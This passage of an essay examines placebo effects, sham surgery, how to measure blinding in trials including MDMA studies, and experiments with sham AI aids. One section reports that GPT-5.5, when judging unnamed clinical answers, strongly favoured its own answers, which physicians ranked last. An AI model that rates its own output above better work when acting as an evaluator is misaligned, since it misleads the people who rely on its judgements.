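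Mike Hall, who argues in the magazine *The Skeptic* that sham surgery helps nobody, does not think this was a placebo effect. He points out that the difference was small and that patients who know they have had no treatment are less likely to report improvement. Also, both surgical groups got physiotherapy afterwards, which is itself a treatment for shoulder pain, and the untreated group did not. Hall complains that enthusiasts treat an operation's failure to beat a sham as a success for the sham, which he calls the "ShamWow fallacy", a name borrowed from the science communicator Jonathan Jarry.

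The physiotherapy objection is a good one, although patients had only one to four sessions. Beard and colleagues concede that they can't say why the surgical groups did better, and suggest rest after surgery and rinsing of the joint as other possible causes. Departures from the plan also complicate the result. Within six months, 42% of the sham group had not had the sham operation, and some patients assigned to surgery had cancelled because their shoulders improved while they waited. Among patients who kept to their assignment, the gap between sham and no treatment grew to 5.3 points. But these patients may differ from those who didn't, so this comparison no longer has the protection of random assignment.

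### Placebo against nothing across 60 conditions

Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche wrote their review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They looked for trials that randomly assigned patients to a placebo or to no treatment, and found 202 with usable results. The conditions ranged from seasickness to high blood pressure.

In the 158 trials that scored outcomes on a scale, the placebo groups did better by 0.23 standard deviations on average. In 44 trials that counted successes and failures, failures were 7% less common with a placebo. The reviewers concluded that placebos in general have no important clinical effect. Only 16 of the 202 trials met their standard for low risk of bias, and smaller trials tended to report larger effects.

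The size of the effect varied with how the outcome was measured. It was 0.26 when patients reported the outcome themselves and 0.13 when someone else assessed it. It was also 0.26 for outcomes that an observer recorded but that depended on the patient's cooperation, such as how hard someone blows into a machine. Laboratory results, such as blood sugar, were slightly worse with a placebo than without. *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters* covers 26 trials from an earlier edition of the same collection and reports a similar split, with physical measures improving by 0.22 and biochemical ones worsening by 0.17. Some of the physical improvement could have come from patients trying harder because they thought they had been treated.

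The question is hardest to answer for pain. In four German trials, patients with headaches, back pain or arthritis who had six to eight weeks of sham acupuncture reported an average of 16 millimetres less pain on a 100-millimetre scale than patients who had no treatment. In three other pain trials with low risk of bias, the difference was 3 millimetres. The German patients expected a comparison of two kinds of acupuncture and were not told that one might be a placebo. Across the whole review, trials in which patients were not told about the placebo found effects twice as large as the rest (0.39 against 0.19), but this difference depends heavily on the German trials and is not statistically significant without them. Needles and machines also worked better as placebos than pills did. If that is right, an operation should be a strong placebo.

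All of these comparisons are flawed because untreated patients cannot be blinded to getting nothing. Besides rating their symptoms more harshly, these patients may drop exercises they would otherwise have done, which also makes the placebo look stronger than it is. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche cite a review of laboratory pain experiments in which biased reporting accounted for at least part of the apparent effect.

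Untreated people also look for help elsewhere, which biases the comparison in the other direction. In 13 acupuncture trials, they took more painkillers than the placebo patients. If the pills worked, they narrowed the gap between the groups and hid part of the placebo effect. The reviewers suspect that the two biases partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much, and the balance must vary from trial to trial.

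### Feeling better without breathing better

In asthma, researchers can check how patients feel against a measurement of their breathing. An inhaled drug opens the airways quickly, and a spirometer measures how much air a patient can force out in one second. *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma* (Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues, 2011) used this approach to compare a drug, two placebos and no treatment in the same people.

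Researchers in Boston screened 79 patients and kept the 46 whose lung function rose by at least 12% after a dose of albuterol, a standard drug for opening the airways. Of these, 39 finished the study. Each patient made four visits, three to seven days apart, and got a different one of these at each visit, in random order: an albuterol inhaler, a dummy inhaler, acupuncture with a sham needle, or nothing. They then went through all four twice more, for 12 visits in total. Patients stopped using their own quick-relief inhalers at least eight hours before each visit. Staff measured lung function at the start and every 20 minutes for two hours. Patients rated their improvement from 0 (none) to 10 (complete), which the researchers converted to a percentage.

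| Average result | Albuterol | Dummy inhaler | Sham acupuncture | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement that patients reported | 50% | 45% | 46% | 21% |
| Rise in lung function | 20.1% | 7.5% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| Share of occasions when lung function rose by 12% or more | 77% | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Patients who believed the treatment was real | 73% | 66% | 85% | not applicable |

The subtractions used for surgery give opposite results for the two outcomes. On reported improvement, the dummy inhaler beat no treatment by 24 points and the drug beat the dummy by only 5, a difference that could be due to chance. On lung function, the dummy beat no treatment by 0.4 points and the drug beat the dummy by 12.6, a large change that patients could not reliably feel.

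Without the untreated visits, a researcher might have mistaken the 7.5% rise in lung function after the dummy inhaler for a bodily placebo effect. Lung function rose by almost as much when patients sat in the clinic and repeated the breathing test. Some earlier asthma researchers reported that dummy drugs, when strongly recommended, opened the airways, but most of them had no untreated group, and the two teams that did found no placebo effect. Because lung function partly depends on how hard a patient tries, the lack of a difference here is more convincing than it would be for a blood test.

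Part of the 24-point gap in reported improvement may not reflect a change in feeling, because patients who have just inhaled something may think they ought to report a benefit. Wechsler and colleagues consider this unlikely, because patients who got nothing still reported 21% improvement, when a wish to please the investigators should have led them to report none. This argument is not very strong, since patients could round up their answers at every visit and round them up further after a treatment. Patients also knew when they were getting nothing, having gone without their usual inhaler that morning, and could compare that visit with the others. However, the scale could not record worsening, and most untreated answers were at zero, so the real gap was larger if some of those patients felt worse.

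The study was a pilot that used a single, unvalidated rating scale of the researchers' own, and they did not ask about symptoms before each treatment. However, they describe a trial of 610 people with asthma that showed a similar pattern. Doctors who presented a placebo optimistically improved patients' reports but not objective measures. Optimism about a real drug, montelukast, improved neither.

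### Why asthma and surgery point different ways

Patients given the dummy inhaler reported about one standard deviation more improvement than patients given no treatment. That is roughly eight times the figure for sham surgery and twice the upper end of the interval around that figure. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The Boston trial and the surgical trials differed in several ways, and the most important is probably time.

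Asthma patients gave their ratings within two hours, whereas the surgical trials that Karjalainen and colleagues pooled typically followed patients for a year. The reviewers argue that an expectation created by a single event should fade unless something renews it, and point out that the placebo effect in acupuncture studies peaked at 12 weeks and had gone by 52. The exception for vertebroplasty, where outcomes were measured after only a month, fits this account. CSAW fits it less well, because the gap between sham and no treatment shrank only from 4.2 points at six months to 3.6 at a year. Physiotherapy could explain a lasting gap, since the benefits of exercise do not wear off as an expectation does, but that is a guess.

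Long follow-up also gives patients time to recover naturally, whereas asthma does not go away in an afternoon. CSAW's patients would have made most of their improvement over the year without an operation, which left less for belief to relieve.

The questions also differed. Surgical patients usually rated their current pain or function, and researchers calculated the change. Asthma patients rated their improvement directly, minutes after learning whether they would get a treatment, which may have drawn their attention to what they had received. Asking about current breathlessness before and after each visit might well have produced a smaller gap. The Boston trial is therefore strong evidence that a treatment ritual can change what people report within hours, but it provides no evidence that the effect lasts for months.

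### Does felt relief count as a benefit?

The argument that it did starts with why patients see a doctor. Someone with a sore knee wants it to stop hurting, and no instrument measures pain better than the patient's own account. Doctors accept that account when they judge a painkiller, so it seems unfair to reject it when the relief follows a sham. Wechsler and colleagues distinguish disease, the fault in the body, from illness, the patient's experience of it. The drug treated both, but the sham treated only the illness. They also cite laboratory studies in which placebos changed brain activity and the release of neurotransmitters that influence symptoms, which suggests that patients aren't reporting at least some of the relief just to be polite. Their abstract calls placebo effects potentially "clinically meaningful".

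The best argument on the other side also comes from asthma. After using the dummy inhaler, patients felt their symptoms had improved by about half, but their airways were no more open than with no treatment. Breathlessness is a warning, and a person who stops noticing it may put off the drug that would help. The same researchers therefore advise doctors to rely more on objective measures in asthma care, though they accept that emergency visits and quality of life may matter more to patients than a spirometer reading.

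Patients can get this relief without a sham, because an effective treatment comes with the ritual of being treated too. Those who took albuterol reported as much improvement as those who took the placebo, and they could also breathe better. The case for using a placebo on purpose is therefore limited to complaints that have no effective treatment. Even then, a doctor may have to mislead the patient to get the full effect, if the difference between trials that disclosed the placebo and trials that did not is real.

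Felt relief seems to be a real benefit when the symptom is the whole problem and patients feel better rather than only saying they do, but that doesn't justify every treatment that produces it. Beard and colleagues acknowledge that their trial could mean the real and sham operations both work, whatever the mechanism, and that surgeons could go on offering either. They find it more plausible that neither does enough good to matter. Karjalainen and colleagues go further and argue that, without a large placebo effect, surgeons cannot justify an ineffective operation by patients' belief in it. A general anaesthetic is a lot of risk to take for relief that comes mostly from natural recovery. Andrew Carr, who led CSAW with Beard, seems to agree. According to Hall, he stopped performing the operation and now recommends physiotherapy.

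## How can one tell whether people guessed what they received?

Subtracting the sham arm's results from the real arm's isolates the specific effect only if patients in both arms had the same belief about what they received. In the Houston knee trial, the missing breathing tube could have revealed the sham. At each follow-up visit, Moseley and colleagues asked all patients to guess which procedure they had undergone.

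### How a blind fails

In drug trials, side effects often reveal who received the drug, which researchers call functional unblinding. Someone who takes psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, usually notices it the same day, and so does the therapist in the room. A visible benefit can also reveal the treatment. For example, a patient whose chest pain stops the day after a heart procedure has good reason to think he got the stent. A provider can reveal the treatment through a remark or a change of manner. A person comparing unnamed AI assistants may recognise one of them by its writing style.

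Some patients try to find out for themselves which treatment they received. *Implications for blinding in clinical trials with THC-containing cannabinoids* describes interviews with 53 participants in a trial of nabiximols, a cannabis extract. Eight had thought about testing themselves for THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. One woman tested herself twice during the treatment, and three other participants did so after it ended. Two men denied at the interview that they had unblinded themselves, though they had admitted it at earlier visits, so asking participants directly can miss some unblinding.

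### The blinding index

In 2004, the biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed a blinding index that is calculated separately for each arm. It is the share of people who guess their group correctly minus the share who guess wrongly. It runs from −1 (everybody is wrong) to +1 (everybody is right), and 0 means equal numbers guessed right and wrong. People who answer "don't know" count in the total but as neither right nor wrong. In a small trial of manual therapy for nerve pain, reported in *A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy*, the control arm had 11 people. One guessed correctly, six thought they had the real treatment and four were unsure, so the index was (1 − 6) / 11 = −0.45.

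In Houston, 13.8% of sham patients guessed at two weeks that they had had the sham, and so did 13.2% of the patients who had had lavage or débridement. If everyone named a group, the rest thought that their operation was real:

- Sham arm: 13.8% right − 86.2% wrong = −0.72
- Operated arms: 86.8% right − 13.2% wrong = +0.74

If a fifth of each arm had been unsure instead, the values would be −0.52 and +0.54.

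The indexes of +0.74 and −0.72 both reflect a common belief among patients that their operation was real, although taken alone the first suggests a broken blind and the second a very successful one. Let *r* be the share of operated patients who think their operation was real, and *s* the share of sham patients who think so. The index is 2*r* − 1 for the operated arm and 1 − 2*s* for the sham arm, and the two add up to 2(*r* − *s*). The sum is zero when *r* equals *s*, so equal and opposite indexes mean that the belief is equally common in both arms. The blind has then held, because whatever the belief adds to patients' scores, it adds to both arms, and subtracting one arm's scores from the other's removes it.

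A Houston patient with no clue about their treatment should still have guessed "real", because two in three patients did have surgery on the joint. Hope also makes patients more likely to guess "real". *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a pilot trial of chiropractic adjustments, describes this pattern as "wishful thinking". It can move the indexes towards +1 and −1 even when the blind is intact.

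The table applies the arithmetic to Houston, to a Chinese acupuncture trial and to three invented trials in which everyone names a group.

| Trial | Real arm: guessed "real" | Sham arm: guessed "real" | Index, real arm | Index, sham arm | Gap in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston knee trial, two weeks | 86.8% | 86.2% | +0.74 | −0.72 | 0.6 points |
| Acupuncture for diabetic nerve pain | 100% | 90% | +1.00 | −0.81 | 10 points |
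| Invented: nobody has a clue | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| Invented: most people work it out | 80% | 20% | +0.60 | +0.60 | 60 points |
| Invented: everybody guesses wrong | 0% | 100% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −100 points |

The acupuncture figures come from Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*. All 42 patients with real needles guessed correctly, but 19 of the 21 sham patients also thought their needles were real, so the correct guesses alone do not show that blinding failed.

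The last column is an index that *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* proposed in 2024. It works for arms of unequal size, like Houston's, whereas Bang's index suits arms of equal size. It also scores the last row sensibly. An older index, published by James and colleagues in 1996, scores that trial as perfectly blinded because nobody guessed correctly. But those patients clearly had clues and misread them, so only patients in the sham arm would hope to benefit.

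Researchers often treat values between −0.2 and +0.2 as random guessing, and some extend the limit to 0.3. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call these cut-offs ad hoc and prefer to report the value with its confidence interval. In the Houston trial, with about 60 sham patients and 120 others, the gap of 0.6 points is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so the guesses rule out a large failure of blinding but not a modest one.

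The word "unblinded" can also mislead. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* applies it to any arm with an index of 0.2 or more, and explains that this means more correct guesses, not a broken blind. By that threshold, the real-needle arms of acupuncture trials would count as unblinded on average. In the 54 trials that *Blinding Measured* reviewed, the average index was +0.34 with real needles and −0.20 with sham ones, so both groups leaned towards guessing "real", the first more strongly. The reviewers thought 33 of the trials might be adequately blinded. Of these, 23 had a positive result, compared with 13 of the other 21. Weaker blinding did not go with more positive results, although 54 trials are too few to rule out a moderate link.

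Researchers checked the blinding in only 13 of the 62 sham-controlled surgical trials that Karjalainen and colleagues reviewed, although 47 of the trials relied on outcomes that patients reported themselves, where a broken blind matters most. Even when researchers do ask participants to guess, answers can be missing. Jureidini, Moncrieff and colleagues (2023), in *Treatment guesses in the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study*, reanalysed a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine and found guesses recorded halfway through the trial for only 151 of the 221 adolescents who had taken the drug or a placebo.

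### When a correct guess means that the treatment worked

A drug's benefit alone can produce a large gap in belief between the arms, so such a gap does not prove that blinding failed. For example, a drug without side effects might relieve half of the people who take it, while a fifth of the placebo group recover anyway. If everyone who feels better guesses "drug" and everyone else guesses "placebo", half of the drug arm guess right and half guess wrong, so the index is 0. In the placebo arm, 80% guess right and 20% guess wrong, so the index is +0.60. The belief that one received the drug is 30 percentage points more common in the drug arm, even though the only clue was the benefit. If researchers discarded every trial with such a gap, they would discard many treatments that work.

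The usual remedy is to ask early, before the treatment has had time to help. A correct guess on the first evening probably comes from a side effect or a careless remark. The fluoxetine researchers collected guesses at week 6 of a trial whose outcome Jureidini and colleagues assessed at week 12. This is a compromise, because some patients would have improved by week 6. The guesses collected at two weeks in Houston have the same weakness, because the sham patients were already in less pain. Asking only once, early on, would miss clues that appear later, so it makes sense to ask repeatedly, as Moseley and colleagues did.

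Researchers can also ask people why they guessed as they did. "My mouth went dry" suggests that a side effect revealed the treatment, whereas "my knee stopped hurting" may not mean that blinding failed. These answers help only if people know what led to their guess, and many will have noticed both a side effect and an improvement. There is also no agreed way to word the question or analyse the answers, according to *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia*.

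How much benefit people expect is more relevant than which treatment they guess they received. If researchers record these expectations before assigning people to groups, the treatment cannot have influenced the answers. A second measurement after treatment shows whether one group has become more hopeful than the other. Moseley and colleagues measured expectations two weeks after the procedure, and the three groups averaged 3.5, 3.5 and 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. These similar averages are good evidence that the sham was convincing, but patients already knew how their knee felt when they recalled their expectations.

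These checks cannot fully separate benefit from belief. A patient whose real relief leads her to guess correctly that she got the drug may then feel more hopeful and report still more relief. A blinding index measures how unevenly belief is spread, but not how much that belief changed the outcome. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues say that the size of this bias is still hard to estimate, but that it is often negligible when belief is independent of the treatment arm.

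### When most participants know

The problem is acute with MDMA (ecstasy). Lykos Therapeutics tested the drug for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in two large trials, giving the MDMA and placebo groups the same psychotherapy. In the second trial, with 104 participants, the average PTSD score fell by 23.7 points with MDMA and 14.8 with placebo, a difference of 0.7 standard deviations, according to *Psychedelic assisted psychotherapy (2020–2025)*. *MDMA-assisted therapy for moderate to severe PTSD* reports clinically meaningful improvement in 45 of 52 participants on MDMA and 29 of 42 on placebo.

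Most participants in the trial of MDMA psychotherapy for trauma correctly guessed whether they had received the drug or a placebo, according to Scientific American's *FDA's Rejection of MDMA Psychotherapy for Trauma Draws Criticism from Psychedelic Experts*. Real benefit is a weak explanation for these guesses. People feel MDMA within hours, and the trial measured lasting relief at 18 weeks, so that relief can't explain a correct guess on the day of the dose.

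*Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research* (Flameling, Aday and van Elk, 2023) points out that participants who know which group they are in can widen the difference in outcomes, because those who recognise the drug expect to get better and those who notice nothing may expect to get worse. According to Clinical Trials Arena, Lykos replied that functional unblinding was very unlikely to explain the effect adequately.

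Other placebo research gives a rough idea of how much expectancy might contribute to the MDMA result. A participant who knows she got the placebo is in a similar position to an untreated patient. Across the trials that Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche pooled, placebo beat no treatment by 0.26 standard deviations when patients reported the outcome, an effect that would explain just over a third of the MDMA result. But hope for a publicised drug with an overwhelming immediate effect could be much stronger than hope for an ordinary pill, as the Boston asthma patients' gain of a full standard deviation from a dummy inhaler suggests. Expectancy probably explains some of the MDMA result, but the trials can't show how much.

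In June 2024, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 10–1 against recommending MDMA-assisted therapy for PTSD. Their main concerns included unblinding and the selection of participants, according to BioSpace's *FDA Rejects Lykos' MDMA-Assisted PTSD Therapy After Negative Adcomm* (2024). The FDA turned down Lykos's application that August and published its rejection letter in September 2025. The letter does not list unblinding among the three issues that blocked approval, which Psychedelic Alpha's *Unpacking FDA's MDMA Rejection Letter and the Road Ahead for Lykos* identifies as a failure to record drug effects that staff considered positive, too little evidence that the benefit lasts, and selection bias.

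The third issue, selection bias, is also connected with blinding. HCPLive (2025) attributes this bias to participants who had used MDMA before. Such people are better able to recognise the drug and more likely to expect it to help.

Some researchers doubt that unblinding undermines a trial. They argue that random assignment guarantees that the average difference between the arms comes from the treatment, so the hope a drug inspires can be regarded as part of how it works. *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* presents this argument along with the concern that an effect that depends largely on hope may not last, and may shrink as expectations change. The argument is somewhat persuasive for a patient deciding whether to take the drug this year, but it doesn't help a regulator who must decide whether MDMA itself does anything that another dramatic experience plus therapy would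 not.

Under the FDA's final guidance on psychedelic trials, issued in July 2026, unblinding does not disqualify a trial but raises the standard of evidence. Results should be "strongly persuasive and robust" enough to overcome the possible bias, as quoted in Mondaq's *Psychedelic Drug Trial Design Clarified In FDA Final Guidance*. The agency suggests giving participants questionnaires about their expectations before random assignment and at the end of treatment, and having them rate on a scale how certain they are of their guess. It also lets companies replace the inert placebo with a low dose of the drug or with another drug that mimics some of its effects, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Psychedelics*.

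A low dose that people can feel makes guessing harder when used as a control, but if it also helps patients, the trial will understate what the full dose does. Telling participants less can also make guessing harder. In the protocol for a trial of MDMA with intensive exposure therapy, *Adapted Massed Exposure Therapy Enhanced with MDMA for PTSD (aMETEMP)*, participants don't know how many arms there are or which doses are possible, so they have less to compare their experience with.

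By October 2026 the FDA had not approved any classic psychedelic or any drug of MDMA's type, according to National Law Review's *Tell Me What You Want, What You Really, Really Want*. Compass Pathways' completed application for psilocybin as a treatment for resistant depression may be an early test of the new standard. The application rests on three trials with more than 1,000 participants, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*.

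### When the assessor knows

An assessor who knows that a patient had the real treatment may score an ambiguous answer generously. In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and his colleagues collected 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 36% more favourable to the treatment, enough to make a useless treatment seem to cut the odds of a bad outcome by about a third. A year later, the group found that unblinded assessors who used rating scales reported effects 0.23 standard deviations larger than blinded assessors did, which is as large as the average advantage of a placebo over no treatment.

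MetaBLIND, a 2020 study led by Helene Moustgaard and co-written by Hróbjartsson, did not find this bias. It compared blinded with unblinded trials of the same treatment, using 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses. For subjective outcomes, the odds ratio in trials with unblinded assessors was 1.01 times that in trials with blinded assessors (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18). When patients reported their own outcomes, the odds ratio in unblinded trials was 0.91 times that in blinded trials, but the interval, 0.61 to 1.34, is too wide to rule out a substantial bias.

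The two results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Hróbjartsson's earlier studies compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial, so the patients, treatment and research quality were the same for both. But there were few such trials, and researchers may be more likely to use both kinds of assessor when they already suspect bias. MetaBLIND has far more trials, but they differ in many ways besides blinding, and these differences can hide a bias or make one appear where there is none. Some trials reported as blinded also had a blind that failed, which would make blinded and unblinded trials look more alike.

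The within-trial comparisons are better evidence that knowing the treatment can distort a judgement. MetaBLIND is a good reason not to subtract a fixed amount from every unblinded trial. Results in surgery also vary. Open trials exaggerated the benefit in the comparison by Rajkumar and colleagues but hardly did in the one by Karjalainen and colleagues, who suggest that a sham trial may be unnecessary when open trials consistently show no benefit.

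### Recognising an assistant by its prose

When people compare two AI assistants with the names removed, the blinding depends on whether they can recognise the writing. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from three general AI models and OpenEvidence, a tool made for doctors. The physicians did not know which systems were in the study, and they saw each pair of answers in random order and identical formatting.

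The researchers still thought citations might reveal the vendor to physicians, because systems differ in which sources they cite and how they cite them. They therefore randomly assigned two-thirds of the physicians to see only the text, in the main test, and the other third to see the citations too, in a secondary test. The results were similar, which suggests that citations did not distort the ratings much, but doesn't show that the plain text concealed the vendor.

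GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its pairings, so a physician who knew it tended to write shorter answers could often have picked it out. The 78 of 149 physicians who had OpenEvidence accounts preferred its answers by a wider margin than those without accounts did, although both groups rated it well. Account holders may have recognised a familiar style and trusted it. The difference could also arise if people who like that kind of answer are more likely to sign up, or if users had become used to it. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, although the researchers who analysed the ratings are independent of the company.

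Asking each physician to guess which system wrote each answer would help separate these explanations. The researchers could ask after the last rating, then subtract the share of wrong guesses from the share of right ones. But a physician who thinks OpenEvidence is the best tool may credit it with whichever answer she liked, so the objection about real benefit applies here too. One solution is to have a second group of physicians, with the same mix of users and non-users, guess which system wrote each answer without rating anything.

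Experts can be poor at recognising a source. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues include a French test in which renowned violin soloists tried to tell new instruments from old ones. The soloists guessed right 15 times and wrong 18 times for the new violins, an index of −0.09. For the old violins, the index was +0.14.

In an American trial, cardiologists tried to tell whether an AI system or a human sonographer had made the initial reading of a heart scan. The blinding indexes were 0.07 for the AI system and 0.09 for the sonographers. Guesses that named a source were right 57% of the time, slightly better than chance. However, prose gives a reader much more to recognise than a scan reading does.

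Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same unnamed answers that the physicians saw. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, whereas the physicians ranked it last. The average correlation between its rankings of the four systems and the physicians' rankings was −0.20, compared with 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

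This could mean that GPT-5.5 can recognise its own prose. But a model that omits a detail it rates as unimportant also won't rate a rival's answer higher for including it, whether or not it can tell who wrote which answer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the model to pick out its own answers. If it favours them just as much when it fails to identify them, the cause is that it judges answers by the same preferences it writes with, and better blinding won't remove the bias.

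## Does believing that an AI is helping make people do better, or only feel better?

Researchers who study how people use computers test how belief alone affects people's results by using a sham AI, a supposed AI aid that gives no help. They tell people that an AI will assist them with part of a task, change nothing else, and compare the results with and without the sham AI. The difference is the placebo effect.

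### An assistant that does nothing

These experiments need a task in which an AI could plausibly help without the user seeing it work. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) used scrambled words, and players had 45 seconds to click the letters of each word in the right order.

In the first experiment, players read about three versions of the game and were then told which one they had. One made no adjustments. Another supposedly made the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. In the third, an AI supposedly watched the player's face through a webcam, worked out their heart rate and stress, and adjusted the difficulty to suit. Everybody actually got the same 20 words in random order, and the webcam recorded nothing. The team recruited 369 people online and analysed data from 255, excluding most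 of the others because they had failed a short quiz about the instructions. In a second experiment, which had usable data from 75 of 100 players, each person solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it.

In the laboratory study *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) flashed a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and asked people which of two letters it was. Participants wore finger electrodes that supposedly let an AI adjust the pace to their stress, and the screen showed whether the AI was "active" or "inactive".

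Some companies sell computer mice as "AI-assisted" when their only AI feature is a button that opens a chatbot. This prompted von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, to test an ordinary office mouse under three descriptions. Each of 28 students clicked back and forth between targets 675 times. They were told that the mouse was plain for a third of the clicks, that an AI predicted and corrected their movements for another third, and that an AI read signals from a sensor on their other hand for the rest. The researchers staged a small connection error to make the set-up convincing, and no student suspected a trick.

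| Sham AI | People analysed | Expected performance, with AI against without | Measured performance, with AI against without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles that adapt to mistakes (Kosch and colleagues) | 93 against 84 | Higher | 71.1% against 70.6% solved |
| Puzzles that adapt to the webcam, separate groups | 78 against 84 | Not clearly different | 67.6% against 70.6% solved |
| Puzzles that adapt to the webcam, same people | 75 | 24.4 against 21.1 puzzles out of 40 | 61.2% against 60.8% solved |
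| Flashed letters (Kloft and colleagues) | 64 for expectations, 58 for performance | 142 against 130 letters out of 200 (average of answers before and after) | 90.1% against 89.4% correct; 604 against 611 milliseconds |
| Mouse with predictive AI (von Felten and colleagues) | 28 | 5.6 against 3.6 on a 7-point scale | 8.2% against 9.0% of clicks missed |
| Mouse with hand sensor | 28 | 5.6 against 3.6 | 9.0% against 9.0% of clicks missed |

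### What happened to expectations

People expected to do better with an AI in almost every comparison. The exception was the webcam AI in the first puzzle experiment, although it sounded much cleverer than a program that reacts to mistakes. Kosch and colleagues suspect that players could not picture how it worked. The same AI clearly raised expectations when each person played both with and without it. Playing both ways gives people more experience of the game, but it also makes it obvious which version the researchers think is better, and some may have answered accordingly.

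In the second experiment, players predicted 24.4 correct answers with the sham AI and 21.1 without it, but they solved a little over 24 either way. The average forecast was therefore accurate with the sham and about three puzzles too low without it. Perhaps the AI raised people's expectations, or perhaps, as with untreated patients, hearing that they would get no help lowered them. A group that never heard about an AI would have shown which explanation was right.

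In both experiments, players rated their own performance more than a point lower after the game than before it, on a seven-point scale. Ratings fell about as much with or without an AI, probably because the puzzles were harder than people had expected. Ratings were still higher with the sham AI after the game. In the second experiment, the average of the ratings from before and after play was 4.3 with the sham and 2.9 without it.

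Players could have noticed that the mistake-based program did not work as described, because a wrong answer was supposed to produce an easier puzzle and often did not. They still agreed more than the control group that the puzzles had adapted to them. Kosch and colleagues suggest this was confirmation bias, with players taking an easy puzzle after a mistake as proof of adaptation and not noticing when a hard one followed.

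The students with the mouse answered standard questionnaires about workload and usability instead of rating their performance against the other conditions. Their workload scores were 39 out of 100 with the plain mouse, 38 with the predictive AI and 36 with the hand sensor, differences that could easily be due to chance. The cursor behaved the same way throughout, but in interviews students described the predictive mouse as "smoother" and "faster", and one was pleased not to have to make such large hand movements.

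Usability scores were 83 for both the plain and the predictive mouse, but 73 for the mouse with the hand sensor. The drop was significant in the standard test (p = 0.02) but not in the one better suited to such unevenly spread scores (p = 0.10). If the drop is real, the sensor itself is a likely cause, because one student complained of having to "concentrate on my hand". The sham would then not be a fair imitation, because it added a nuisance of its own.

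### Did anyone do better?

The puzzle players and the mouse users did not do better when they believed an AI was helping. For the second puzzle experiment, Kosch and colleagues calculated that the results were 7.7 times more likely if the sham made no difference than if it did. However, players who expected more help from the AI also gained more from its supposed presence (a correlation of 0.28), which Kosch and colleagues count as partial evidence that belief improves performance.

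Practice could produce the same correlation. Players forecast their score before each set of 40 puzzles, and by the later set they were better at the game and knew how the earlier one had gone. Someone who got the AI later would expect more from it and do better with it, while someone who got it first would expect less and do worse. Half the players got the AI first and half got it later, which keeps practice from distorting the averages, but practice can still distort the correlation.

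The letter experiment is the exception. People answered 7 milliseconds faster when the screen said the AI was active, and got 0.7 percentage points more letters right. Over 200 letters, that is a little more than a second saved and one or two extra correct answers, whereas they had expected about 13 extra correct answers from the AI. Practice alone made them 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment.

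Small as it is, the gain is interesting because people usually buy speed with mistakes, and here both improved. To find out how, Kloft and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model, a standard description of quick choices. It treats a decision as a pile-up of noisy evidence for one answer or the other, which ends when the evidence reaches a threshold. The researchers estimated three quantities from the pattern of right and wrong answers and their timing:

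- The rate at which evidence accumulates was higher with the sham AI.
- The threshold was slightly further away, meaning that people wanted a little more evidence before they answered.
- The time left over for seeing the letter and pressing the key was shorter, especially among people who had read a negative description of the AI.

People gathered evidence faster, which more than made up for their extra caution, so they answered sooner and slightly more accurately. The model describes this change but not its cause. Kloft and colleagues suggest that people felt more confident.

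After the researchers revealed the deception, 10 of the 64 participants said they had never believed in the AI and 27 said they had been suspicious, yet the gain did not depend on what people said they had believed. If belief caused the gain, disbelievers should have gained less. Some of them may have been reluctant to admit they had been fooled. Or the word "active" on the screen may have made people more alert, whether or not they believed it.

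### Why a warning did not put people off

Kloft and colleagues set out to produce a nocebo effect, the harm that comes from expecting harm. About half their participants read that the AI was cutting-edge and reliable and had improved people's performance. The others read that it was untested and risky and had made earlier users do worse and feel more stressed. Both groups expected to do better with it, and both did slightly better. The researchers conclude that people have an "AI performance bias" that a negative description can't change.

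That claim is too strong for the laboratory data. The warned group's expectations of their overall performance were about half a point lower on the seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from a full point lower to almost no difference. With just over 30 people in each group, the experiment could not rule out that the warning worked moderately well.

Some people may also not have taken in the warning. In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description. The researchers required 46 of them to answer every question about it correctly before continuing, and let the other 44 continue regardless of their answers.

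| Average expectation after reading the warning | Had to understand it | Could carry on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance with the AI (1–7, 4 is neutral) | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Speed with the AI (0–100, 50 is neutral) | 61 | 70 |
| Extra correct answers out of 200 with the AI | 3 | 20 |

Making sure people understood the warning roughly halved their optimism about speed and overall performance, and left them with no clear expectation of getting more answers right. But even people who had just confirmed that the AI made others worse still expected it to make them a little better. No group received a positive or neutral description, so it is unclear how much more optimistic people would have been without the warning.

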